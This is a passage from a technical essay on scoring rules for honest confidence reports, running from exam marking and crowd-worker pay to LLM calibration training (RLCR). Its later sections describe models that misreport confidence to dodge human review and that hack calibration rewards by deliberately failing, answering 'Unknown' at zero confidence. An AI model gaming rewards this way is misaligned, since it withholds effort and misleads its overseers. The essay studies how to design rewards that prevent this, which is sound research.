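The designer chooses how many tickets to offer at each price, and that choice determines the rule, apart from payments that don't depend on the report. The Brier reward spreads the tickets evenly, with a weight of 2 at every price. Reporting 0.85 when p = 0.6 buys tickets priced from 0.6 to 0.85, which lose 0.125 on average, so the loss is 2 × 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.0625, as before. The logarithmic score has a weight of 1/[q(1 − q)], which is 4 at a price of 0.5, 6.25 at 0.8 and about 101 at 0.99, so it penalizes misreports close to certainty much more heavily than the Brier reward does. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) includes a numerical check in which the weighted sum of losses over all thresholds (the ticket prices here) matched the logarithmic score's own measure of loss to four decimal places.

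*Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) credits the original result to Shuford and colleagues in 1966 and a more general version to Schervish in 1989. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that, in the tangent picture, the weight at each price is how sharply the curve bends there. It also notes that strictly proper rules can rank forecasters differently, and that there is no obvious reason to prefer one rule over the others.

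A review threshold is a reason to weight some errors more heavily than others. If the system just compares each report with 0.8, an error matters only when it puts the report on the wrong side of 0.8. A scoring rule can even put all its weight at a single threshold, which *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) interprets as one accept-or-reject decision. But with all the weight at 0.8, all reports on the same side of it get the same score. The reports would stop showing which answers in the queue are most doubtful, and they would be little use if the designer later moved the threshold.

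A compromise keeps some weight everywhere and adds more near t. Suppose the weight is 20 between 0.75 and 0.85 and 2 elsewhere. Reporting 0.85 when p = 0.75 then lowers the expected reward by 0.1, compared with 0.01 under the plain Brier reward. Reporting 0.85 when p = 0.6 lowers it by 0.4225, compared with 0.0625. Reporting 0.7 when p = 0.6 still lowers it by only 0.01, but that error doesn't affect who checks the answer. The extra weight narrows the range of answers for which misreporting increases the total reward, but it doesn't remove the jump in the earlier pipeline. Only a change to the task reward eliminates that range.

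Designers can choose any schedule of scores for right answers, as long as the score never falls as confidence rises and is finite except perhaps at confidence 0 and 1. *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules* (2026) proves that every such schedule has a matching schedule for wrong answers that makes the pair proper.

### Small misreports cost very little

Under the Brier reward, a misreport of 0.1 lowers the expected reward by 0.01, and one of 0.01 lowers it by 0.0001, while a right answer earns a task reward of 1. Because the penalty grows with the square of the misreport, a gain of g from another part of the payoff can offset the penalty for a misreport of up to √g. A gain of 0.04, which a designer could easily overlook, is enough to move the reported confidence from 0.6 to the threshold at 0.8.

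The penalty is also hard to detect because the scores are noisy. If the answer with p = 0.6 is right, a report of 0.7 scores 0.07 better than the honest one, and if it is wrong, 0.13 worse. On average the honest report scores 0.01 better, but the difference on a single answer has a standard deviation of about 0.1. Even if both reports are scored on the same answers, the average difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 380 answers. Training uses many more answers than that, but a weak, noisy incentive corrects a small bias slowly and is easily outweighed by a steadier incentive.

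Multiplying a proper rule by a positive constant keeps it proper and strengthens the incentive. Noarov (2020), in *Will it Rain Tomorrow?*, shows that the rule's shape also matters when rules are compared on a common scale. In that model, an expert can pay for simulations of tomorrow's weather before forecasting and stops when another one isn't worth the cost. After n simulations, the next one raises the expected payment by roughly p(1 − p) × G″(p) / (2n²), where G″ is the curvature of the honest curve. Stronger curvature near a given p leads to more careful forecasts there and larger penalties for misreporting.

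Boutilier uses curvature to limit the harm when a designer knows the reporter's stake only approximately. If every payoff estimate is within δ of the true value, the reporter can gain at most 2δ by misreporting, and the more sharply the curve bends, the less the best report can differ from the truth. The curve only needs to bend sharply near the boundaries between decisions, which again favors putting weight near t.

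### What the guarantee assumes

The proof for the Brier reward makes three assumptions, each of which can fail: the system always learns whether the answer was right, the reporter maximizes its average score, and the report can't change the outcome.

In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) found a large failure of the first kind on Good Judgment Open, a working platform where people forecast public events and receive a Brier score averaged over the time a question is open. If the event happens early, the question closes and only the early forecasts count toward the average. If it doesn't happen, later and easier forecasts are included too, so the early ones count for less.

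Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of the period and can't happen afterwards. An early forecast of x counts fully if the event happens but only half if it doesn't, so its average cost is

0.6(1 − x)² + 0.4 × ½x².

The minimum is at x = 0.75, where the penalty is 0.15, compared with 0.168 for an honest 0.6. In a more extreme case, an initial forecast of 74% scores best for an event with a 10% chance of happening in the first two weeks of a year and no chance later. The daily Brier score is still proper, but the averaging rule removes the incentive for honesty because the outcome determines how much a forecast counts. If a training pipeline recorded wrong answers half as often as right ones, the same arithmetic would make 0.75 the best report for p = 0.6.

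Early forecasts of whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office were too high, broadly as this incentive would lead one to expect, although Sempere and Lawsen doubt that forecasters inflated them deliberately. Good Judgment told them that it already knew of the flaw and had raised it during an earlier US government forecasting program, but the other participants voted against correcting it. Good Judgment's in-house platform for top forecasters uses a proper scoring rule. Weighting each forecast by its share of the full planned period fixes the flaw by making a question that closes early count for less.

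The second assumption fails when forecasters compete for prizes, because a forecaster who wants to finish near the top cares about rank instead of average score. Sempere and Lawsen simulated tournaments of ten yes/no questions in which only the top five places counted. The most successful group randomly moved their forecast on the question closest to fifty-fifty to 0% or 100%. A training method that kept only the best-scoring of several outputs could similarly encourage extreme reports. With p = 0.6, a report of 1 scores better than a report of 0.6 whenever the answer is right, which is 60% of the time, even though its average score is much worse.

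Risk aversion has the opposite effect. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, consider a payment of 100 × [1 − (c − outcome)²]. For an answer with p = 0.6, an honest report earns 84 or 64, averaging 76, while a report of 0.5 always earns 75. A risk-averse reporter may give up one point on average for that certainty. If the designer knows the reporter's attitude to risk, transforming the payment can restore honesty. Paying in chances to win a fixed prize can work without that knowledge. The basic training method responds to average reward, so it should be largely free of this problem, but methods that clip or rescale rewards may not be.

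Forecasters often convert average Brier scores into *skill scores*, which measure improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the greatest improvement possible. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the original score is proper, so the true probability may no longer be the best report. For the Brier version, though, the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

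The third assumption is the hardest to guarantee for a model that writes both the answer and the report. The lowest expected penalty, p(1 − p), is 0.24 when p = 0.6 but zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong. A model can therefore improve its score by giving such an answer, whereas a weather forecaster can't make it rain.

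## Certainty-based marking in education

A student in an exam, like a language model, produces both an answer and a judgment of how reliable it is. *Certainty-based marking*, also called confidence-based marking, scores the two together. In 1994, University College London (UCL) introduced a version for medical students, which the physiologist Gardner-Medwin described in *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science*. After each answer, the student chooses a certainty level of 1, 2 or 3. A right answer scores that number of marks, and a wrong answer scores 0, −2 or −6 respectively.

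### Where the switch points come from

If an answer has probability p of being right, its average mark is

- p at level 1
- 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 at level 2
- 3p − 6(1 − p) = 9p − 6 at level 3.

Level 2 has a higher expected mark than level 1 when 4p − 2 > p, which gives p > 2/3. Level 3 has a higher expected mark than level 2 when 9p − 6 > 4p − 2, which gives p > 0.8.

| Probability of being right | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
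|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | **0.6** | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | **0.8** | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 | **2.1** |

The highest of the three lines at each p forms a convex curve with corners at 2/3 and 0.8, so this is a coarse proper scoring rule. It isn't strictly proper, because students who are 82% and 99% sure both do best at level 3. Moving from level 1 to level 2 buys three tickets at a price of 2/3 each, and moving from level 2 to level 3 buys five at 0.8 each.

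Certainty-based marking puts all its weight on two switch points, so a student who crosses one by a little loses more than under the Brier score. A student with a probability p = 0.75 of being correct who claims level 3 loses 0.25 marks on average, or 2.8% of the nine marks between the best and worst results. Under the Brier score, reporting 0.8 instead of 0.75 loses an average of 0.25% of the range. Students also gain nothing by answering wrongly on purpose, since an honest student's average mark rises with p, from 0 at p = 0 to 3 at p = 1.

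Small changes to the penalties can remove the incentive to report confidence honestly. In *Confidence-Based Marking*, Gardner-Medwin discusses a similar scheme in which levels 1, 2 and 3 earn 1, 2 and 3 marks for a correct answer and lose the same number for a wrong one. If the student's chance of being right is p, the average marks are 2p − 1, 2(2p − 1) and 3(2p − 1), which are all zero at p = 0.5. Above that point level 3 is always best, so students who use levels 1 and 2 as intended score lower on average than those who always claim to be sure. Below it, leaving the question blank is best.

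### Seventeen medical exams

In an early trial, UCL students used the scheme for voluntary revision before exams. The software presented 6,950 true/false questions over 107 sessions. Students were right on 56% of level 1 answers, 71% at level 2 and 83% at level 3. Each figure falls within the range where that level earns the highest expected mark, but this is a weak test of honesty. Students should choose level 3 whenever they are at least 80% sure, so an average of 83% suggests that some level 3 answers had less than an 80% chance of being right.

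The main evidence comes from 17 first- and second-year exams, each with 250 to 300 true/false questions and more than 300 students. *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) compared the reliability of certainty-based scores with that of the number of right answers on the same papers. Reliability means how consistently an exam ranks students. The measures included Cronbach's alpha, a standard index of how far the questions measure one underlying ability, and the correlation between students' scores on the odd and even questions.

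| Measure | Number right | Certainty-based |
|---|---|---|
| Cronbach's alpha | 88.7% | 92.4% |
| Correlation between the two halves | 0.814 | 0.859 |
| The same, for the bottom third of each class | 0.428 | 0.560 |

Some of this gain could come from measuring a second stable trait, the ability to judge one's own answers. But certainty-based scores on one half of an exam also predicted the number of right answers on the other half slightly better than number-right scores did (0.829 against 0.814), so the certainty levels carried some information about knowledge itself.

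In *Optimisation of certainty-based assessment scores* (2013), Gardner-Medwin analysed 17 UCL exams, adding a small bonus or deduction for certainty to the ordinary percentage score. This raised the correlation between scores on the two halves of an exam from 0.80 to 0.86, as much as adding 57% more questions would have.

These results show that students' certainty levels were informative, but not that the marking scheme made students report honestly, because no comparison group rated its certainty with nothing at stake. Students also don't seem to have simply maximized their average mark. At every certainty level, they were right more often in exams than in voluntary coursework, so they claimed less certainty for equally reliable answers when the result counted. Honest reporting gives the best average mark whatever the stakes, so this shift looks like risk aversion.

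The exam analysis supports the same conclusion. Where students' certainty levels didn't match their accuracy, it raised their scores by recalculating their marks at the level that did. This added more than 2% to the score on 18% of papers for underconfidence, but on only 3.1% for overconfidence. The adjustment meant no student could blame a fail on poor calibration, but students who expected it would have had less reason to report their certainty carefully.

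### Trials at other universities

Students elsewhere have been less eager to use the scheme. *Use of certainty-based marking in a second-year medical student cohort* (Schoendorfer and Emmett, 2012) describes four weeks of optional online quizzes offered to 400 students at the University of Queensland. Between 8% and 15% used them each week, compared with 40% to 46% for ordinary quizzes in the previous module. The marking may not be the only reason, because the third week's quiz used the ordinary format and only 9% took it. In a survey, 57% agreed that certainty-based marking was useful, 67% that it took more time, and 86% that it suited revision better than exams.

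A trial in Nijmegen tested whether certainty-based marks lead students to seek help. Hendriks, Bakker and colleagues (2019), in *Certainty-based marking in a formative assessment improves student course appreciation*, gave 389 students the UCL marks in one of two practice modules and ordinary marking in the other. A confident error scored −6 and produced a message advising the student to contact an instructor, who was in the room. Students asked for help about 0.22 times per hour under both kinds of marking, although the median conversation lasted 110 seconds with certainty marks and 90 without. Their scores on the related exam questions didn't differ. Only five or six exam questions covered each module, so the trial could easily have missed a small effect on scores.

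The scheme is now available in Moodle, a widely used platform for online courses. Moodle's *Using certainty-based marking* advises teachers to use the scheme only for questions with a single response, because a student can be sure of one part of a compound answer and unsure of another.

### A continuous version

Three levels tell an examiner little about how sure a student is within each band. At Örebro University in Sweden, Karlsson and Lunander (2025), in *A Continuous Scoring Function for Confidence-Based Marking using Multiple Choice Questions*, let students report any whole percentage from 25% to 100% on questions with four options. A right answer earns the stated confidence x, so 70% earns 0.7 points. Let f(x) be the score for a wrong answer. The average score is then px + (1 − p)f(x), and for it to peak at x = p, the slope of f must be −x/(1 − x). This gives

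f(x) = x + ln(1 − x) + constant.

They chose the constant so that a guess, honestly reported at 25% confidence, earns nothing on average. A wrong answer then scores −0.55 at 70% confidence and −1.45 at 90%. At 100% the formula gives minus infinity, so they capped the penalty at −5. With that cap, anyone at least 99.26% sure does best on average by reporting 100%.

The rule is a smooth version of the UCL marks. It gives tickets at price q a weight of 1/(1 − q). This weight is 3 at q = 2/3 and 5 at q = 0.8, which matches the number of tickets at the two UCL switch points.

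The test had 20 questions, and 126 statistics students took it after a 15-minute introduction, with a table of penalties in front of them. The median student's average confidence exceeded their accuracy by only one percentage point, but individuals ranged from 28 points too low to 49 points too high. Typical students overrated their answers when they stated high confidence and underrated them when they stated low confidence. Karlsson and Lunander estimated that the median student lost 1.08 points by misjudging their confidence, a considerable loss next to the median score of 4.5, and one student lost almost 42 points.

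It is less clear whether the students were trying to maximize their scores. The top-scoring fifth earned five points toward the final exam, the next fifth earned four, and so on down to one. The students were therefore competing on rank, which can reward exaggeration even when the score for each question is proper. Karlsson and Lunander raise a similar concern about pass marks, since a weak student might overstate confidence to have some chance of passing.

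### Paying crowd workers to admit doubt

Companies that pay people online to label data face a similar problem, because workers paid per answer have reason to guess. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) let workers skip questions and designed a payment that makes skipping the better choice whenever their confidence is below a threshold T. The employer places a few questions with known answers at random positions and bases the payment on those alone. The payment starts at a small sum. Each right answer to a known question multiplies it by 1/T, each skip leaves it unchanged, and any wrong answer reduces it to zero. With T = 0.5 and three known questions, the payment could start at 10 cents and double with each right answer, up to 80 cents.

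Answering a known question multiplies the expected payment by p/T, which is more than 1 exactly when p is above T, while skipping leaves it unchanged. The worker doesn't know which questions count, so the same rule is best for all of them. A version with several confidence levels works similarly.

An additive payment can also make honesty the best strategy, for example by giving a third of 80 cents for each right answer, half as much for a skip and nothing for an error. But someone guessing at random on two-option questions would earn 40 cents on average under that plan, compared with 10 cents under the multiplying one. Shah and Zhou prove that the multiplying payment is the only one that makes honesty the best strategy and gives the minimum to a worker whose attempted answers to the known questions are all wrong.

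They also prove that no payment rule that encourages honesty can always pay the minimum to workers with no right answers, if those workers include people who skipped every question. Under such a rule, someone unsure of every question would lose nothing by guessing. A rule that encourages honesty therefore has to pay more for skipping questions than for answering them wrong.

Shah and Zhou tested the method on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They ran nine tasks, with 35 workers per task on each of three payment plans. Error rates among attempted answers were much lower with the new payments than with a fixed sum per right answer, at similar or lower total cost. On the multiple-choice tasks, majority votes among several workers were also more accurate in most cases, often with half the errors or fewer. Workers on the fixed plan couldn't skip questions, so some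 of the improvement may have come from the skip option rather than the incentive, and the experiment can't separate the two. Shah and Zhou called these results preliminary and didn't expect workers to master a new payment rule within a few minutes.

### When people see the incentives

*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) used an economics experiment to test more directly whether a proper rule makes people truthful. It studied the binarized scoring rule, a version of the Brier score that pays in chances to win a fixed prize, so that risk aversion shouldn't matter. The computer picked a red or a blue urn, and participants knew the probability of red, for example 8 in 10. They reported how likely red was. After a report of q, the chance of winning $8 was 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. Because the true probability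 was on the screen, the researchers could identify every false report.

All participants were told that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning. One group of 60 also saw the exact chances attached to each possible report, and another group of 60 didn't. The group that saw the chances gave false reports 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the other group. When the true probability wasn't 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%. In those cases, more than half of the first group's false reports lay between the true probability and 50%.

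A middling report is tempting because it greatly improves the chance of winning in the bad case and only slightly lowers the overall chance. If the true probability of red is 0.8, an honest report wins 96% of the time when the urn is red and 36% when it is blue, or 84% overall. Reporting 0.7 changes these to 91% and 51%, or 83% overall. Reporting 0.5 gives a 75% chance with either urn, and some participants wrote that they chose it for that reason.

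Other versions of the experiment support this explanation:

- A third group also had a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning. Its false reports fell to 32.5%, still well above the rate without numbers.
- A fourth group learned the payoffs only from feedback after each round. Its false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.
- When the researchers offered the same pairs of chances as a plain choice, with no mention of beliefs, most people didn't pick the best pair.

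Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which proper rules produced better reports than improper ones, and improper rules produced better reports than no payment, so they don't conclude that incentives are useless. Their experiment shows that proving a rule rewards honesty doesn't establish how people will respond to it. They recommend testing whether people report more truthfully when they know the payoffs, and asking coarser questions with starker incentives, such as whether a probability exceeds the cutoff that matters for the decision. The UCL marks are closer to that advice than a full percentage scale is, and UCL students also had extensive practice before their exams.

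The appeal of a safe 75% should matter less for a language model than for a student, because training responds mainly to average reward, although small misreports still lose little reward. Under proposals to grade language models with penalties stated in the question, the model's position is more like the students', since it has to act on a description of the marks.

### The same exam with review added

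The exam schemes avoid the hardest part of the review problem because the examiner marks every answer, whatever its certainty level, and a student who chooses level 1 gets no help with the answer. Employers of crowd workers check only some answers, but they choose which ones in advance, so a worker can't avoid a check by claiming to be sure.

Suppose instead that a UCL examiner saved time by accepting all level 3 answers as correct. Every level 3 answer would then earn 3 marks, right or wrong, and a student with p = 0.3 would gain 2.7 marks on average by claiming to be sure.

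Now suppose the examiner marks every answer, but a tutor corrects the level 1 answers first and the student keeps the credit. Level 1 then always earns 1 mark, so level 2 earns more on average only when 4p − 2 > 1. This raises the threshold for choosing level 2 from p = 2/3 to p = 0.75. A student with p = 0.7 should choose level 2 under the original rules, for an average of 0.8 marks, but now does better by claiming to be unsure.

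## Rewarding correct answers and accurate confidence together

Most benchmarks for language models use a cruder marking scheme than the UCL exams. A right answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both earn 0. The usual task reward in training has the same form. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that declining to answer is never the best choice under this scheme, however unsure the model is. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while declining earns 0.

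The scheme can rank a less reliable model higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. It scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

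### A penalty that sets the threshold

Their remedy is an old one from human exams, a penalty for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). Answering then earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive exactly when p is above t. With t = 0.8, an error costs 4 points. A model with p = 0.7 would lose 0.5 on average by answering and should decline, while one with p = 0.85 would gain 0.25.

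Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the marks, since a model can't adjust to a penalty that isn't stated. They tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple check against made-up answers, in which the model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The check lowered every model's score under ordinary accuracy (GPT-5 fell from 0.49 to 0.42), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The check raised every score when the question stated marks equivalent to a penalty of 1 per error, with GPT-5 rising from 0.18 to 0.30.

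The models responded to the stated marks, but not enough. Without the check, stating the marks raised GPT-5's score at a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.18. At penalties of 3 and 9, which correspond to thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. The experiment used only prompting, so it doesn't show what the models would learn from training on such marks.

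An error penalty also rewards the model only for judging correctly whether p is above or below t. A review system often needs more detail, for instance to rank the answers in the queue, so the reward has to depend on the stated probability itself.

### Why a confidence reward can't stand alone

If the Brier reward replaces the 1/0 reward, an honest report earns −p(1 − p) on average. A model can then earn the highest available reward, 0, by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0.

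If the reward depends only on accurate confidence, an answer that is certain to be wrong earns as much as one that is certain to be right, and more than any uncertain answer. On most questions, the model can't be certain of being right. When its probability p of being correct is below 0.5, its expected reward rises as p falls, because a likely failure is easier to predict than a toss-up.

Damani and colleagues ran this experiment on a model that already answered questions well. When they continued training with the Brier reward alone, the model switched to empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its accuracy fell to zero while its Brier score was perfect. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result on four datasets with both the Brier and the logarithmic score, and accuracy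 never exceeded 0.03%.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) trains models on a logarithmic score with a capped penalty and no separate reward for correctness. According to Damani and colleagues, an earlier version of that work showed that accuracy is maintained if the reward applies only to the part of the output that states the confidence, an idea that leads toward rewarding answers and confidence reports separately. When Damani and colleagues tested their own version of this method, accuracy held at 62.0%. The stated confidence was close to the model's accuracy on average but barely higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so it is a poor guide for a reviewer.

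### Correctness plus Brier

Damani and colleagues add the two rewards together, in a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². The average is

p − p(1 − p) − (c − p)² = p² − (c − p)².

For any given answer, the last term makes c = p the best report. An honest model then earns p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If it can choose between answers with p = 0.6 and p = 0.3, honest reports earn 0.36 and 0.09. A deliberate error still earns 0, but any honest attempt with some chance of success now earns more.

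However, the incentive to try harder is weak on hard questions. Raising p from 0.05 to 0.10 adds only 0.0075 to the average reward, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.0925. Under the correctness reward, either increase adds 0.05. A model trained with RLCR therefore has less reason to work on questions it almost always gets wrong than it would under the correctness reward, even though it never gains by failing on purpose.

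### What RLCR did in training

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The model wrote out its reasoning, gave an answer, discussed what might be wrong with it and then stated its confidence. Damani and colleagues trained one version on 15,000 math problems and another on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure.

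The experiments compared RLCR with training on correctness alone, and with an alternative that takes more compute, in which a second 7-billion-parameter model learned to predict whether the first model's answers were right. The second model had no influence on those answers.

Each cell in the table shows calibration error and separation. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers across ten confidence bands. Separation measures how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

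| Training questions → test questions | Correctness only | Correctness only, plus classifier | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA → HotpotQA | 0.37 / 0.50 | 0.07 / 0.66 | 0.03 / 0.69 |
| HotpotQA → six other datasets | 0.46 / 0.50 | 0.24 / 0.58 | 0.21 / 0.68 |
| Math → math | 0.26 / 0.47 | 0.10 / 0.78 | 0.10 / 0.67 |
| Math → five other datasets | 0.49 / 0.52 | 0.33 / 0.55 | 0.25 / 0.60 |

Accuracy was nearly the same with RLCR as with the correctness reward on the kind of question used in training. On HotpotQA it was 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with the correctness reward, and on math it was 72.7% and 72.9%, respectively.

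The model trained with the correctness reward stated a confidence between 0.9 and 1 for almost every HotpotQA question, so a review system with a threshold of 0.8 would have sent almost nothing to the expert. The model trained with RLCR reported confidences across the whole range, and they tracked its accuracy closely.

The comparison with the classifier is less one-sided. On math, the classifier separated right from wrong answers much better than RLCR did (0.78 against 0.67), and a review queue built from its scores would probably have contained more of the errors. RLCR did better on questions from a new subject and needed only one model. A variant of RLCR first trained on 500 worked examples of doubt also reached 0.78 on math, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, partly because it had started putting stray numbers in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt raised that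 accuracy to 49.8%.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written discussion of doubts. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the discussion, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the correctness-trained model to discuss its doubts lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The gains were smaller in other tests. With Qwen3-8B, a newer model, RLCR reduced calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.36 to 0.23. On unfamiliar subjects the error stayed around 0.2, and models sometimes reported high confidence in contradictory answers. Average calibration error can also make a model look better than it is. On CommonsenseQA, every method was right about 90% of the time, so the correctness-trained model looked well calibrated because it always reported being nearly sure.

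### When giving up earns more

RLCR gives the Brier reward and the correctness reward equal weight. This turns out to be as far as a designer can go. Suppose the Brier reward counts double. An honest model then earns

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1),

which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. A deliberate error at a confidence of 0 still earns 0, so the model does better by giving up on every question that it would probably get wrong. Tan and colleagues call this *confidence reward hacking*. The next table shows the average reward for an honest report under five rewards, with deliberate errors in the first column of figures.

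| Reward | Deliberate error | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Brier only | 0 | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Correctness + Brier | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 0 | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Correctness + logarithmic | 0 | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

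With a Brier weight of k, a model gains by deliberately failing whenever p is below 1 − 1/k. This rules out raising the Brier weight as the obvious way to offset the incentive to misreport that review creates. In the earlier pipeline, which accepted unreviewed answers as correct, a Brier weight of 10 was needed just to stop the model from gaining by misreporting its confidence in an answer with p = 0.6. On answers that receive an ordinary verdict, that weight would make deliberate failure the better choice for every p below 0.9. Raising the task reward to match would remove the incentive to fail, but it would also increase the gain from avoiding review.

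Tan and colleagues set out what a reward must satisfy to rule out this kind of hacking. Let f(c) be the total reward for a right answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the total for a wrong one. They require three things:

- **Proper scoring.** For any given answer, the honest report earns the most.
- **Interpretability.** Higher confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one.
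- **Best effort.** An honest model's average reward rises with its probability of being right.

A weaker version allows the honest report to tie with others and the rewards to stay level instead of rising or falling. The paper also shows that proper scoring implies interpretability, so a designer has only two things to check.

Best effort matters because a model can always make itself less accurate. If its best attempt has probability p = 0.4 of being correct, it can reach any lower probability by sometimes answering with nonsense. Whenever a lower probability earns a higher average reward, the model gains by deliberately answering worse.

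Their theorem turns the conditions into a simple test. For smooth rewards, the weaker version holds exactly when there is a weight w(c), never negative, such that

f′(c) = w(c) × (1 − c) and g′(c) = −w(c) × c,

and when a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence. If the weight is positive everywhere, the strict version holds too. The weight is the number of tickets on offer at price c, in the earlier picture of a proper rule as a series of bets, and for the Brier reward it is 2 everywhere.

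The tangent picture explains the new condition, which applies at the lowest confidence. The line for a report of c runs from g(c) at p = 0 to f(c) at p = 1, so its slope is f(c) − g(c). The line is tangent to the honest model's curve at p = c, so the curve has the same slope there. The slope of a convex curve never decreases from left to right, so if the curve doesn't slope down at its left end, it doesn't slope down anywhere.

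A designer can therefore test a proper reward by checking that a right answer at zero confidence earns at least as much as a wrong answer at zero confidence. RLCR just passes, because both earn 0. Doubling the Brier reward makes it fail, because the right answer then earns −1 and the wrong one still earns 0. The logarithmic score fails at any weight, because a right answer at zero confidence earns minus infinity. Damani and colleagues had already proved the special case in which the task reward is constant, and they drew the same conclusion about the logarithmic score.

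With the doubled Brier reward, the average reward falls only until p = 0.25, but giving up earns a higher reward than trying until p = 0.5. Between those values, a small improvement raises the average reward, but not enough to match the reward for giving up.

### Whether models find the loophole

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) on two math datasets, on HotpotQA and on a version of HotpotQA with two sources removed from each question. Neither removed source is relevant in the easy questions, one is relevant in the medium questions, and both are relevant in the hard questions. They also trained Qwen 3 (4B) on two of the datasets and Gemma 4 (E2B) on one, and the results largely agreed with the theory. The table shows how often Qwen 2.5 was right on the two datasets where hacking was most severe.

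| Reward | HotpotQA, sources removed: easy | medium | hard | DeepMath: easy | medium | hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| Correctness + Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

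Doubling the Brier reward reduced the model's right answers by 16% on easy HotpotQA questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. The incentive should produce roughly this pattern, since hard questions are more likely to fall below p = 0.5. Late in training, the model gave up on some questions, giving an answer such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

The collapse on DeepMath went further than the incentive alone can explain. The model could answer more than half of the easy questions, and an honest attempt at a question with p above 0.5 still earns more than giving up. Perhaps p started below 0.5 on most questions, and the model then stopped making the attempts it could have learned from.

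Models don't always exploit the loophole. The doubled Brier reward left accuracy almost unchanged on ordinary HotpotQA and on BigMath, the other math dataset, even though the model was right on only about 32% of the hard BigMath questions. Damani and colleagues also found that the logarithmic score led to hacking in one task but not another. In a toy task where the model had to predict the next draw from an unknown distribution over five options, it learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, and its accuracy was 0, compared with 34.4% under the Brier reward. On HotpotQA, the same logarithmic reward gave 59.5% accuracy, only slightly below RLCR, with no sign of hacking. The researchers suspect that whether hacking occurs depends on the data and the size of the model.

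So a training run without hacking is weak evidence that the reward is safe. Hacking can also be hard to see in overall accuracy, because a model may get better at easy questions while it abandons the hard ones. Tan and colleagues warn that overall accuracy may even rise. A developer would need to track accuracy by difficulty, since the hard questions are the ones human reviewers would want to see.

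Tan and colleagues kept the logarithmic score by giving it a weight of about 0.19 and limiting confidence reports to between roughly 0.005 and 0.995. With these settings, a right answer always earns at least as much as a wrong one, and the model's accuracy matched that of correctness-only training on all four datasets.

However, passing the test doesn't guarantee full effort. One of the rewards Tan and colleagues tried gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. This is the rule Karlsson and Lunander used for their exam in Örebro, apart from a constant and the cap on the largest penalty. It satisfies all three conditions, but accuracy on DeepMath fell to 33.1%, 22.6% and 29.2% on the easy, medium and hard questions. Tan and colleagues describe accuracy under the non-hackable rewards as largely similar to accuracy under correctness-only training, but this reward is the clear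 exception. One possible reason is that it rises even more slowly than RLCR's when p is low. At p = 0.4, an honest model's expected reward is 0.09, compared with 0.16 under RLCR and 0.4 under the correctness reward.

### Choosing which way to err

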